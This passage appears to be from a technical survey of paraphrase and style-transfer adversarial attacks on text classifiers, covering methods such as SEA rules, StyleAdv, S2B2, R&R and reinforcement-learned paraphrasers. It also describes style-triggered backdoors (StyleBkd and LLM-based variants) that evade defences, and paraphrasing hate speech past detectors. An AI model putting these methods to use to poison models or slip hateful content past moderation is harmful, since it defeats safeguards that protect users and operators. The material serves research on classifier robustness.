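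A rewrite's score is P(x′|x), the probability that the translation systems turn x into x′, divided by P(x|x), the probability that they return x unchanged. Without the division, good paraphrases would score low whenever a sentence had many of them, because they share the probability. The researchers used crowd workers' ratings to set the minimum score at 0.0008, so a rewrite could be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original. They tested rewrites on the model until one changed its prediction or the scores fell below the minimum.

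They compared this procedure with crowd workers, who had ten attempts per example and saw immediately whether each had worked. Other workers then judged whether the successful rewrites kept their meaning. On a sentiment classifier, people produced a valid adversarial example in 25% of cases and the automatic method in 26%. When people instead chose the best of the machine's top five rewrites, the figure rose to 33%. The machine's rewrites differed from the originals by 9 characters on average, compared with 43 for people's.

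Ribeiro and colleagues turned rewrites into rules by isolating the words that had changed. One model they attacked answered questions about pictures by choosing among four options. It answered "What color is the tray?" correctly with "pink", but answered "Which color is the tray?" with "green". The shortest rule that describes this change is What → Which. Adding the next word gives What color → Which color, and replacing that word with its part of speech gives What NOUN → Which NOUN.

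The shortest rule is too broad, because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The researchers therefore kept only rules for which at least 90% of the resulting rewrites reached the minimum score. From these they selected a small set R to maximise

Σ_x max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the sentence after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if the rewrite counts as equivalent and changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Because of the "max", each sentence counts only once, for its best rule, so a rule that causes the same errors as another adds little. People then checked the selected rules and rejected any that changed the meaning.

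Changing "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" turned 3.9% of the picture model's correct answers into errors, probably because its training questions never began with "Which". Changing "color" to "colour" did the same to 2.2%. BiDAF, the question-answering system that Gan and Ng also attacked, lost 3% of its correct answers when questions ended in two question marks instead of one. Replacing "movie" with "film" turned 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions into errors. Several of these rules are word substitutions or punctuation changes, even though they came from whole-sentence paraphrasing.

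Small percentages like these can hide a serious fault. Nie (2019) points out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post on the paper, that the percentages aren't adjusted for how many inputs a rule applies to. If only 2.2% of the questions contained the word "color", the spelling rule would have worked every time.

Finding such rules by hand is difficult. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing an interface for writing rules, with immediate feedback. Their best sets of up to ten rules overturned 3.0% of correct predictions on the picture questions and 3.3% on sentiment. When the same people instead picked acceptable rules from the machine's suggestions, the rules overturned 14.2% and 10.9%, and the work took less time. The suggestions still needed human review,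 since people accepted on average fewer than nine of the 20 rules suggested for the picture questions.

### Choosing paraphrases greedily

An attacker may have to reword several sentences of a review or an email. With 15 paraphrases for each of 20 sentences, there are 16²⁰ versions of the text, counting the original, which is far too many to test. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a greedy search instead. The search tries the available paraphrases of each sentence, keeps the change that most raises the probability of the wrong label, and repeats. It stops when that probability reaches 70% or when it has reworded a set share of the sentences, usually 20%. One pass over the 20-sentence text takes up to 300 queries.

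Paraphrasing one sentence is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. A delighted customer of a dog groomer wrote that the pricing was also cheaper than at "some of the big name conglomerates". The attack changed the sentence to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", and an LSTM's prediction for the whole review went from 100% positive to 100% negative.

A greedy search can miss the best combination, but under some conditions there is a limit to how much it loses. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only the parts of the text in the set S. The function f is submodular if changes have diminishing returns, meaning that for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any further part i,

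f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

If this holds, m greedy choices raise the score by at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the increase the best m choices would achieve. This doesn't guarantee that the label will change. For example, if the best three changes would raise the score by 1 and the label changes at 0.8, a greedy search could stop at 0.63 and fail.

The same guarantee applies to how Ribeiro and colleagues choose their rules, whatever the classifier, because overlapping rules always have diminishing returns. For rewording a document, the guarantee depends on the classifier. Suppose a review contains two sentences of praise, and either is enough for a "positive" label. Rewording one has no effect, but rewording both changes the label. Returns then increase, and a greedy search gains nothing from its first rewording.

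Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network, which scans a text through a small window. The proof requires windows that do not overlap, no negative weights in the last layer, and replacements that all raise the output. It also omits the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The other is a recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs, with positive weights and a memory of only one number. The LSTM they attacked had 512 units. Both proofs also assume that each change replaces one word vector with another, but rewording a sentence can change its length. The theorems therefore give some support for greedy search but guarantee nothing about the attacks in the experiments.

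In those experiments, a second stage replaced up to 20% of the words, using the classifier's internal gradients to decide which. The full attack is therefore white-box, although the sentence stage needs only probabilities. It cut the LSTM's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5% on fake news, from 99.7% to 31.1% on spam and from 96.4% to 30.0% on Yelp reviews. The contribution of the sentence stage is clearer for the convolutional network, for which the paper also gives results with word changes alone. The combined success rates here follow from its accuracy before and after the attack:

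| Dataset | Words only | Sentences, then words |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 45.4% | about 62% |
| Spam | 45.3% | about 51% |
| Yelp reviews | 55.9% | about 75% |

Paraphrasing helped least on spam, even though the attack could reword 60% of the sentences. It helps most when the attacker is allowed to change only a few words. On Yelp reviews, changing up to 10% of the words fooled the LSTM about 5% of the time. When the attack first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%.

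### Separate limits on meaning and grammar

The attacks described so far take finished sentences from a translation or paraphrase model. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, produced rewrites by changing the original a little at a time. Their RewritingSampler picks a random position, masks the word there, and has BERT assign a probability to every possible replacement. It multiplies each probability by

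exp(−κ · max(0, σ − similarity))

and draws a replacement at random from the result. The similarity is the cosine between two vectors, one for the original and one for the new sentence, each the sum of the vectors of the sentence's main words. Replacements that keep the similarity above σ incur no penalty. Below σ the penalty is steep, because κ is 1,000. A replacement that falls short by 0.001 keeps 37% of its probability, and one that falls short by 0.01 keeps less than 0.005%. After many such steps, the whole sentence may have changed.

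A sum of word vectors does not depend on word order, so the sampler can restructure a sentence freely. It turned "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier's label changed from world news to business. For the same reason, the measure cannot distinguish the two flights in the PAWS example.

The sampler never learns from the target classifier, but it does use the category labels of the training texts. For each category, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on texts from all the other categories, then used it to rewrite texts from the excluded one. The copy that rewrites sports items therefore tends to choose words from business, technology and world news. This makes the classifier more likely to make errors, but it also makes the correct label more likely to change.

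The researchers counted a rewrite as a success only if it met two limits, which they could adjust independently. Its similarity to the original, measured with the same kind of word vectors, had to be at least 0.95 under the strict setting and 0.90 under the loose one. To exclude ungrammatical text, its perplexity could be at most twice the original's under the strict setting and five times the original's under the loose one. The table shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT after attacks by TextFooler, the word-substitution method, and by the sampler, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. MR is a collection of short film reviews.

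| Dataset | TextFooler, strict | Sampler, strict | TextFooler, loose | Sampler, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 84.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| MR | 60.1% | 60.7% | 38.7% | 26.9% |
| Yelp | 49.1% | 23.5% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| IMDB | 26.7% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 14.2% |

The sampler did better everywhere except on MR under the strict limits. It also did better on two entailment datasets, cutting accuracy on one of them to 48.4%, compared with 78.4% for TextFooler. But the comparison favours the sampler, because it searches with nearly the same similarity measure that is later used to judge which rewrites count. TextFooler uses a different measure and stops at the first rewrite that fools the classifier, even if that rewrite then fails the limits.

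On AG's News, Xu and colleagues also tried replacing five neighbouring word pieces at once instead of one. This lowered the classifier's accuracy from 55.6% to 49.3% under the loose limits, but weakened the attack under the strict limits, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 81.5%. Larger replacements produce more varied paraphrases, but fewer of them stay close enough to the original.

Even a rewrite that stays close to the original by this measure can get the facts wrong. In one successful attack, the paraphraser changed Colgate-Palmolive from a "toothpaste maker" to a "software maker" in a news item about job cuts. The classifier changed its label from business to technology, which is arguably correct for the new text.

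## How does a style-transfer model become an attack?

In most classification tasks, a text's style should not affect its correct label. A news item has the same topic when rewritten in Shakespearean English, and a hostile review is still hostile when rewritten as a tweet. Qi and colleagues built an attack on this premise. If a style-transfer model changes a text's style but keeps its content, the correct label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's output is an error.

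Style can be defined as the patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are independent of meaning. By that definition, style can change without changing meaning, but a real system still has to separate the two, and not everyone accepts that this is possible. Researchers have also used the term "style transfer" for systems that turn complaints into praise. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) calls this attribute transfer and treats it as a different task, because it changes what a sentence means. An attack on a sentiment classifier has to preserve the sentiment of the text, so attribute transfer would be useless for it.

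### Early systems lost the meaning

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, tested three neural style-transfer systems as a way to protect anonymous writers from software that profiles people by how they write. Each system encodes a sentence in a form that is supposed to keep its content but not its style, then generates a new sentence in the target style. Gröndahl and Asokan read 100 outputs per system on each of four datasets and counted the acceptable paraphrases. The last column shows their own system, ParChoice, which relies mainly on grammatical rules and lists of synonyms.

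| Dataset | CAE | BT | A4NT | ParChoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 2% | 3% | 31% | 54% |
| Blogs | 15% | 3% | 44% | 59% |
| Two bloggers | 1% | 0% | 16% | 60% |
| Trump and Obama speeches | 0% | 0% | 6% | 61% |

A4NT's scores are inflated because it often returned its input unchanged. Without those copies, its score on the blogs falls from 44% to 2%. Twenty participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how well rewritten restaurant reviews preserved the original meaning. They saw only outputs that differed from the input. The average was 0.8 for CAE, 0.9 for BT, 1.7 for A4NT and 2.7 for ParChoice.

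If attacks were judged by success rate alone, the worst paraphrasers would have ranked highest. An LSTM was 91% accurate at identifying which of two bloggers wrote a text. CAE and BT cut this by 74 and 77 percentage points, but they did so by repeating words that were common in the other blogger's posts.

### STRAP removes one style and adds another

Krishna and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SCPN, treated style transfer as a form of paraphrasing. They named their system STRAP, for "style transfer via paraphrasing". The main obstacle was training data. A model could learn to turn tweets into biblical prose from pairs of sentences with the same content in both styles, but hardly any such pairs exist. STRAP creates its own:

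1. A paraphraser, f_para, rewords every sentence x in a collection of texts in one style, such as Bible verses. The result, z = f_para(x), has roughly the same content but less of the style.
2. A second model, the inverse paraphraser f_Bible, learns to turn z back into x. Because x is a genuine verse, the model learns to write like the Bible. Krishna and colleagues trained a separate inverse paraphraser for each style.
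3. To put a new sentence s into biblical style, the user computes f_Bible(f_para(s)). This removes the sentence's old style and then adds the new one.

The tweet "Its so disrespectful I hate itttttt" became "For 'tis so rude, I have a sick regard" in the style of Romantic poetry. A line of poetry, "For the foul thief is just at your gate", became "the wicked thief art at thy door" in biblical style.

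The first step works only if the paraphraser changes sentences a lot. Krishna and colleagues trained it on only 75,000 of the 50 million pairs in ParaNMT-50M, the back-translation corpus behind SCPN. They discarded pairs that shared more than half their words, pairs that kept the shared words in much the same order, and pairs whose meanings seemed too different. They also trained a classifier to recognise 11 styles, including those of James Joyce and song lyrics. It identified the style of 88.9% of original sentences but only 42.5% of paraphrased ones. With a paraphraser trained on unfiltered pairs, the figure was 51.5%. A classifier retrained on paraphrased sentences still got 65.8% right, so a good deal of style survived.

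On a dataset of formal and informal sentences, 67.7% of STRAP's outputs were in the requested style, but only 27.5% were when the researchers skipped the first step and fed sentences directly to the inverse paraphraser.

Both models are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. STRAP depends on GPT-2's earlier training on large amounts of text to keep the meaning and write grammatically. When Krishna and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with an LSTM that had no such training, more outputs were in the requested style, but their average similarity to the dataset's reference rewrites fell from 72.5 to 43.8 out of 100.

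They also found that a common way of scoring these systems was easy to fool. Some researchers averaged style accuracy, similarity and fluency separately over the whole test set, then combined the three averages. Krishna and colleagues wrote a program that copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise printed a random sentence in the target style. The copies raised its similarity score and the random sentences raised its style score, so its combined score of 58.9 narrowly beat two serious systems, which scored 58.7 and 58.5. Krishna and colleagues proposed combining the scores for each sentence first:

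J = (1/|X|) · Σ_x ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

X is the test set. For each sentence x, ACC is 1 if the output is in the target style and 0 otherwise, FL is 1 if the output is grammatical and 0 otherwise, and SIM is the output's similarity to the correct meaning. An output now has to do well on all three measures to score well. The copying program scored 7.3%, the two earlier systems 20.0% and 18.6%, and STRAP 45.5%.

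Crowd workers judged 76% of STRAP's outputs on the same dataset to be paraphrases of their inputs, compared with less than 25% for the earlier systems. STRAP reached 76% by always choosing the most probable next word, and the share fell to 57% when it chose words more randomly. An attacker who wants several versions of a sentence in one style needs some of that randomness, because otherwise STRAP produces the same sentence every time.

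Many of STRAP's mistakes begin in the first step and remain in the final output. The paraphraser turned "Have you importuned him by any means?" into "did you ever try to import him?", which the Bible model turned into "hast thou ever tried to import him?" A machine made of "little straws of carbon" became a "Machine made of straw" as a tweet. "Knoxville aint for me" became "i don't know Knoxville" in the style of a telephone conversation.

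### The attack

Qi and colleagues call their attack StyleAdv. It uses STRAP with five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. For a text x that the target classifier labels correctly, it works like this:

1. STRAP rewrites x in each of the five styles.
2. The attacker runs the classifier on the rewrites one by one.
3. If the classifier gets at least one rewrite wrong, the attack has succeeded. If it gets several wrong, the attacker keeps the one closest to x, measured by comparing sentence vectors.
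4. If the classifier gets them all right, the attacker changes STRAP's random seed and starts again, up to a limit of 50 queries.

Trying five styles in each of ten rounds takes at most fifty queries. The attacker needs only the classifier's label, and a failed round doesn't improve the next one. The method uses the similarity score to choose among successful rewrites but sets no minimum, so a bad paraphrase still counts as a success if it is the only rewrite that fools the classifier.

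Qi and colleagues illustrate the attack with the input "This is an infuriating film" and the Bible as the target style. STRAP's paraphraser first rewords the review in plainer language, and the Bible model then produces "How dreadful this movie is". Turning the statement into an exclamation and replacing "infuriating" with "dreadful" and "film" with "movie" is enough to change the classifier's label from negative to positive. The wording may come partly from the book of Genesis, where Jacob realises that he has slept at the gate of heaven and exclaims "How dreadful is this place!", using "dreadful" to mean awe-inspiring.

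Another example includes the output for all five styles. The original review calls a film about "hell houses" (church-run horror shows) an "eye-opener" for anyone who doesn't know about them. BERT or one of the other target classifiers correctly labelled the review positive.

| Style | How the rewrite begins | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | This is a great eye-opener | Positive |
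| Tweets | This eye-opener is for anyone | Negative |
| Bible | This is a great eye-opener | Positive |
| Poetry | Great eye-opener | Positive |
| Lyrics | It's a great eye-opener | Positive |

The successful rewrite does not read much like a tweet. It is the only one of the five without the word "great". Unlike the original and the other four rewrites, it also makes "eye-opener" the subject of the sentence instead of the verdict. Either difference could explain the error better than style does. All five rewrites also omit "houses" from "hell houses", probably because the paraphraser dropped it in the first step.

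### Success rates

Qi and colleagues attacked BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT (11 million parameters) and DistilBERT (65 million). They used SST-2, AG's News and a dataset of sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with each sentence labelled hateful or clean. They compared StyleAdv with SCPN and with an older attack that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN attack makes small changes to a vector representing the sentence, then turns the vector back into text. Qi and colleagues could not get it to work on the news or hate-speech data. The table shows attack success rates.

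| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GAN | 26.42% | 39.40% | 47.53% |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 52.84% | 59.98% | 64.73% |
| SST-2 | StyleAdv | 91.47% | 95.51% | 96.21% |
| AG's News | SCPN | 32.98% | 30.91% | 51.04% |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 58.36% | 80.70% | 89.54% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.56% | 7.56% | 1.36% |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 51.25% | 59.03% | 31.00% |

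StyleAdv's 91.47% success rate on SST-2 means BERT's accuracy falls from 91.7% to about 8%. But people judged only 49.5% of a sample of these successful rewrites valid, so StyleAdv produces real adversarial examples for about 45% of the reviews.

A classifier's accuracy on ordinary text poorly predicts how well it withstands the attack. All three classifiers label about 91% of news items correctly, yet StyleAdv fooled BERT on 58% of them and DistilBERT on 90%. BERT is not always the most robust, since DistilBERT was the hardest to fool on hate speech.

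Some of StyleAdv's lead may also come from having more tries within the 50-query limit. SCPN produces one paraphrase per template, so it can run out of new rewrites, whereas StyleAdv can keep sampling. SCPN's results also vary widely between studies. Against BERT on AG's News, Moraffah and Liu reported a success rate for it almost twice the one here.

Qi and colleagues also measured how natural the successful rewrites were. These are the averages for the attacks on BERT, and lower is better in both columns:

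| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GAN | 4,643.5 | 3.34 |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 553.2 | 3.20 |
| SST-2 | StyleAdv | 228.7 | 1.15 |
| AG's News | SCPN | 343.7 | 4.51 |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 338.8 | 3.14 |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 223.1 | 3.37 |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 263.3 | 1.26 |

The grammar scores are better evidence than perplexity because they come from an independent grammar checker. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, and STRAP is itself a fine-tuned GPT-2, so GPT-2 tends to assign high probability to its sentences. Despite this advantage, StyleAdv had higher perplexity than SCPN on hate speech.

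*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* repeated the comparison on five datasets, after removing capital letters and punctuation. StyleAdv's rewrites now had higher perplexity than SCPN's against all five classifiers (670 versus 568 for BERT, for example). Both attacks scored about 75 out of 100 on sentence similarity, but StyleAdv scored 58 and SCPN 81 on mutual implication, which is the average of the entailment scores in both directions. StyleAdv's rewrites therefore seem to add or drop claims more often than SCPN's.

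### Why did hate speech resist?

SCPN hardly ever fooled the hate-speech classifiers, and StyleAdv did much worse against them than against the film-review classifiers. Qi and colleagues conjecture that the hate-speech classifiers rely heavily on abusive words, which paraphrasing rarely replaces. They add that all paraphrase attacks could share this weakness.

Slurs have few neutral synonyms, and replacing one with a neutral word might make the sentence no longer hateful. But the names of teams and companies are also hard to replace, and StyleAdv still fooled DistilBERT on 90% of news items. Much of the hostility on a forum like Stormfront is also expressed without abusive words. For example, one sentence that *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* rewrote is a complaint that "race mixing is a huge problem" in Oslo.

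The mix of labels could also explain the result. Clean sentences probably make up almost nine-tenths of the test set. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, three separately trained versions of one large classifier all scored exactly 89.50% on this dataset, as they would if they gave every sentence the same label. If most sentences are clean, most of the attacks were attempts to make a clean sentence look hateful, and a faithful paraphrase is unlikely to add anything hateful.

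Someone trying to get past a moderation filter wants to make a hateful sentence look clean. Qi and colleagues give one success rate that combines this with making clean sentences look hateful, so their results don't show how often restyling would hide hate speech. SCPN's 6.56% could even mean that it disguised most of the hateful sentences but made almost none of the clean ones look hateful.

### Style as a hidden trigger

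Qi and colleagues also used STRAP to tamper with a classifier during training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a classifier to give a chosen label whenever the input contains a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Earlier attacks used a rare word such as "cf" or a fixed sentence as the trigger. StyleBkd, the attack by Qi and colleagues, uses a style instead. The attacker restyles some of the training texts, gives them the chosen label, and trains the classifier on these together with the normal texts. The classifier also learns to recognise which texts the attacker restyled. Afterwards, the attacker can get the chosen label for any text by rewriting it in the trigger style.

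With a Bible-style trigger, the attack worked against BERT on 94.70% of SST-2 test sentences, and its success rate was above 90% for every classifier and dataset. It also lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 91.71% to 88.58%.

The researchers then added a defence called ONION, which deletes suspicious words from the input. Against BERT on SST-2, this cut the success rate of the rare-word trigger from 100% to 24.56% and that of the fixed-sentence trigger from 100% to 30.92%. StyleBkd's success rate hardly changed, at 94.59%. ONION looks for inserted words, and a restyled sentence has none to delete, so the result does not show that StyleBkd would evade other kinds of defence. Annotators looking for 40 altered texts among 160 normal ones also did much worse on StyleBkd, with an F1 of 15, compared with 85 for the rare words and 83 for the inserted sentence.

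To choose a trigger, Qi and colleagues ran a probe. For each style, they trained BERT to tell original sentences from restyled ones, a task on which guessing would get about half right. The styles that BERT recognised best also made the best triggers:

| Style | Probe accuracy | Backdoor success on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69% | 94.70% |
| Poetry | 93.09% | 91.61% |
| Shakespeare | 92.64% | 91.94% |
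| Lyrics | 92.59% | 91.49% |
| Tweets | 78.43% | 72.30% |

The probe also helps explain StyleAdv. Qi and colleagues conclude that language models handle style badly, but BERT can clearly detect style when trained to. A more likely problem is that training on ordinary film reviews doesn't teach a classifier that style is irrelevant to the label. However, the probe may measure more than style. SST-2 has unusual formatting, such as "do n't" for "don't", and BERT could have used such details to pick out STRAP's more regular sentences.

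### From STRAP to prompts

Large language models have largely replaced STRAP, which needs a collection of texts and a new training run for every style, whereas a language model needs only an instruction. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts in 14 styles, including those of lawyers, Generation Z and 1940s gangster films. It compared these rewrites with STRAP's in a harder kind of backdoor attack, in which every altered training text must have the correct label.

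When altered texts made up 1% of the training data, the backdoor with a Bible-style trigger worked on 92.0% of SST-2 test sentences for GPT-3.5 and 19.1% for STRAP. With tweets, the figures were 26.1% and 11.7%. The Bible-style rewrites of one dismissive review, "routine, harmless diversion and little else", suggest why:

| Rewriter | Output |
|---|---|
| STRAP | Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones; |
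| GPT-3.5 | Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance. |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-3.5's instructions also specified which sentiment to express, while STRAP had no such guidance. Still, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* when they explicitly told the language model Llama 3.1 not to change the meaning. They restyled 200 news items as Bible verses, poetry and Shakespeare, and used them to activate a backdoor hidden in GPT-3.5's instructions. Llama 3.1's rewrites succeeded more often than STRAP's in all three styles and had lower perplexity.

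Both studies tested backdoor attacks, in which the attacker wants a style that the target model will detect. The studies don't show that prompted rewrites fool a classifier with no backdoor more often than STRAP's rewrites do.

Later attacks on untampered classifiers have used language models too. In *HateBench* (2025), a language model paraphrases hate speech to get it past detectors, without needing a particular style. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tried to disguise machine-written text with a newer style-transfer model, TinyStyler, and with instructions to imitate a specific author. Researchers have also restyled news to mislead fake-news detectors, most recently in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026).

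STRAP has influenced later test data. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for language models, includes SST-2 sentences rewritten in four styles, with settings that match STRAP's. *aiXamine* (2026) tests newer models on restyled SST-2 sentences. On rewrites that nobody had selected to fool it, GPT-5 correctly labelled 93.1% of the tweet versions made without randomness and 82.9% of the Bible versions made with more randomness.

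Some of those errors may be due to faulty rewriting. One negative SST-2 sentence contains the words "you wo n't like roger". The poetry version in *DecodingTrust* begins "You wo n't not like roger", which reverses the meaning, so a model that reads it correctly could be marked wrong.

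## What is gained by steering the paraphraser with the classifier's own scores?

StyleAdv discards every rewrite that fails to change the label. The classifier's scores would show which of those rewrites came close to changing it and are worth revising further.

An attacker can use the classifier's scores to guide a search for rewrites or to train the paraphraser. A search starts afresh on each text and uses the scores of earlier rewrites to decide what to try next. Training makes the paraphraser more likely to produce rewrites that lower the classifier's confidence. Training takes a huge number of queries, but the trained paraphraser can then attack any similar text with only a few.

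### Searching near a sentence's code

It is hard to search in a particular direction among sentences, because there is nothing halfway between "film" and "movie". Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched among lists of numbers instead. They trained a generator G, which turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter I, which turns a sentence into such a list, called its code. Sentences with similar codes should have similar meanings. For a sentence x and a classifier f, the attack looks for

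x* = G(z*), where z* is the code closest to I(x) for which f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x)

The GAN attack that Qi and colleagues compared with StyleAdv uses only the classifier's labels. It draws 100 random codes very close to the code of the original sentence x, decodes them into sentences and runs the classifier on each. If none of them changes the label, it widens the radius by 0.01 and draws 100 more. Once some sentences change the label, it keeps the one whose code is closest to that of x.

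Because the radius can keep growing, the search should eventually find a sentence that fools the classifier, but that sentence may have a completely different meaning. Zhao and colleagues attacked three entailment classifiers with the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. The least accurate classifier got "The man is walking by the dog" wrong. For the most accurate one, the search went as far as "A man is winning a race". That sentence arguably still contradicts the premise, so the correct label is the same, but it is clearly not a paraphrase of the hypothesis.

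The same pattern appeared across 1,260 test sentences. The average distance between the codes was 0.12 for a classifier with 62.0% accuracy and 0.26 for one with 89.0%. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, participants judged the rewrite similar to the original in 81% of answers when the target was an LSTM with 69.6% accuracy, but in only 58% for the most accurate classifier. An attack can therefore succeed as often against a strong classifier as against a weak one, but with much worse paraphrases.

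Moraffah and Liu also shift a sentence's code, but use the classifier's probabilities to choose the direction. Their attack, S2B2, gets its codes from a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder, which compresses a text into a code, and a decoder, which restores the text from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This leaves few gaps between them, so a shifted code usually still decodes into a fluent sentence. The encoder is a version of BERT and the decoder a version of GPT-2, and the attacker tunes both on the classifier's training texts. To attack a text with code z, S2B2 goes through these steps:

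1. Draw 20 random shifts δ₁, …, δ₂₀ from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ.
2. Decode each z + δᵢ into a sentence and run the classifier on it.
3. Give each sentence a loss Lᵢ, which is low if the classifier is wrong or nearly wrong and the sentence resembles the original.
4. Move μ towards the shifts with low losses and start again, up to 50 times.

The loss is

L = max(0, log p_correct − log p_wrong) + λ · (1 − similarity)

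Here p_correct is the probability of the correct label and p_wrong is the highest probability of any other label. The similarity score compares the BERT vectors of the words in the two texts, and λ sets its weight. If the two probabilities are 90% and 8%, the first term is log(0.90/0.08) = 2.42. At 60% and 30% it is 0.69, which shows progress even though the label has not changed. Once a wrong label is the most probable, the first term is zero, and only greater similarity to the original can lower the loss further.

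The fourth step uses evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations to estimate which way a score slopes:

μ ← μ − η · (1/20) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(δᵢ − μ)/σ²

Here σ² = 1 is the variance of the shifts and η = 0.01 is the step size. The update moves μ away from each shift in proportion to that shift's loss, so on balance μ moves towards the shifts with low losses. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities to compute the update, but not its internals.

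Against BERT on AG's News, this is the attack that beat MAYA by 81.2% to 75.2%. Its lead was larger on reviews: 62.2% to 54.7% on IMDB and 66.9% to 52.8% on Yelp. But MAYA also produces its rewrites differently. For a cleaner comparison, Moraffah and Liu tried four ways of using the classifier's output, all with S2B2's codes. The table shows success rates against BERT:

| Use of the classifier's output | AG's News | IMDB |
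|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Labels, to check each rewrite | 75.4% | 45.9% |
| Probabilities, to pick the best rewrite | 77.3% | 52.3% |
| Probabilities, to steer the search | 81.2% | 62.2% |

Steering adds 4 points on news and 10 on film reviews over just picking the best rewrite. Some of that gain may come from extra tries, since the full search can test up to 1,000 rewrites of each text.

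The top row is suspiciously high on news, as SCPN's results were. If many of these undirected shifts removed the words that show the topic, much of the final 81.2% may be items whose content changed. Moraffah and Liu measured quality only with automatic scores for similarity, grammar and perplexity, which aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

### Rewriting and rolling back

The RewritingSampler, which rewrites a sentence a little at a time with BERT, ignores the target classifier while it works. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, developed it into a method called "rewrite and rollback", which queries the classifier at every step. It masks three neighbouring words, has BERT fill the gap with two to four words, and gives the new sentence a score made up of three penalties:

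- 5 times the proportional rise in perplexity over the original
- 20 times the shortfall in similarity below 0.95
- 2 times the gap in log probability between the correct label and the best wrong one

A similarity of 0.90 lowers the score by one point, as does a 20% rise in perplexity. The method always accepts a change that improves the score. If a change lowers the score, the method accepts it with probability e^(−loss), which is 37% for a loss of one point. It can therefore find combinations of changes that work only together, which a greedy search would miss. Every ten steps, a rollback undoes any edit that the classifier's error does not depend on.

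When only rewrites with a similarity of at least 0.95 are counted, R&R made BERT misclassify 54.1% of AG's News items, against 28.8% for CLARE, a strong word-level attack, and 16.8% for TextFooler. On TREC, a set of short questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, R&R's rate fell to 10.8% and CLARE's to 2.5%. The similarity limit favours R&R, because its score includes the same similarity measure with the same threshold. R&R can also need many queries. It works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 steps, so a text that BERT keeps classifying correctly can take 10,000 queries.

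Rollback removes most of the changes, so the results are often close to word substitution, and R&R's developers class it as a word-level attack. In one news item, R&R replaced "private lab" with "bio testing company", and the classifier's label changed from technology to business.

### Training a paraphraser once for all inputs

Roth and colleagues instead trained the paraphraser. They started with a version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, that was already tuned to paraphrase. They attacked two sentiment classifiers. One was a DistilBERT that labels film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. The other was a small model related to RoBERTa that labels financial news sentences from Financial PhraseBank as positive, neutral or negative. The training sets were small, with 2,972 film sentences and 1,370 financial ones, none longer than 32 tokens.

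No list of correct answers exists for this task, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. The paraphraser writes something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned a high one. The reward for a rewrite is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

V is the fall in the classifier's probability for the correct label. δ is 1 if the rewrite meets all five constraints; if it breaks any of them, δ is 0 and so is the reward. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30 and the rewrite meets the constraints, V is 0.65 and 35 × 0.65 = 22.75, which the cap reduces to a reward of 10.

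| Confidence before | Confidence after | Constraints | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | Met | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | Broken | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | Met | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | Met | 5.25 |

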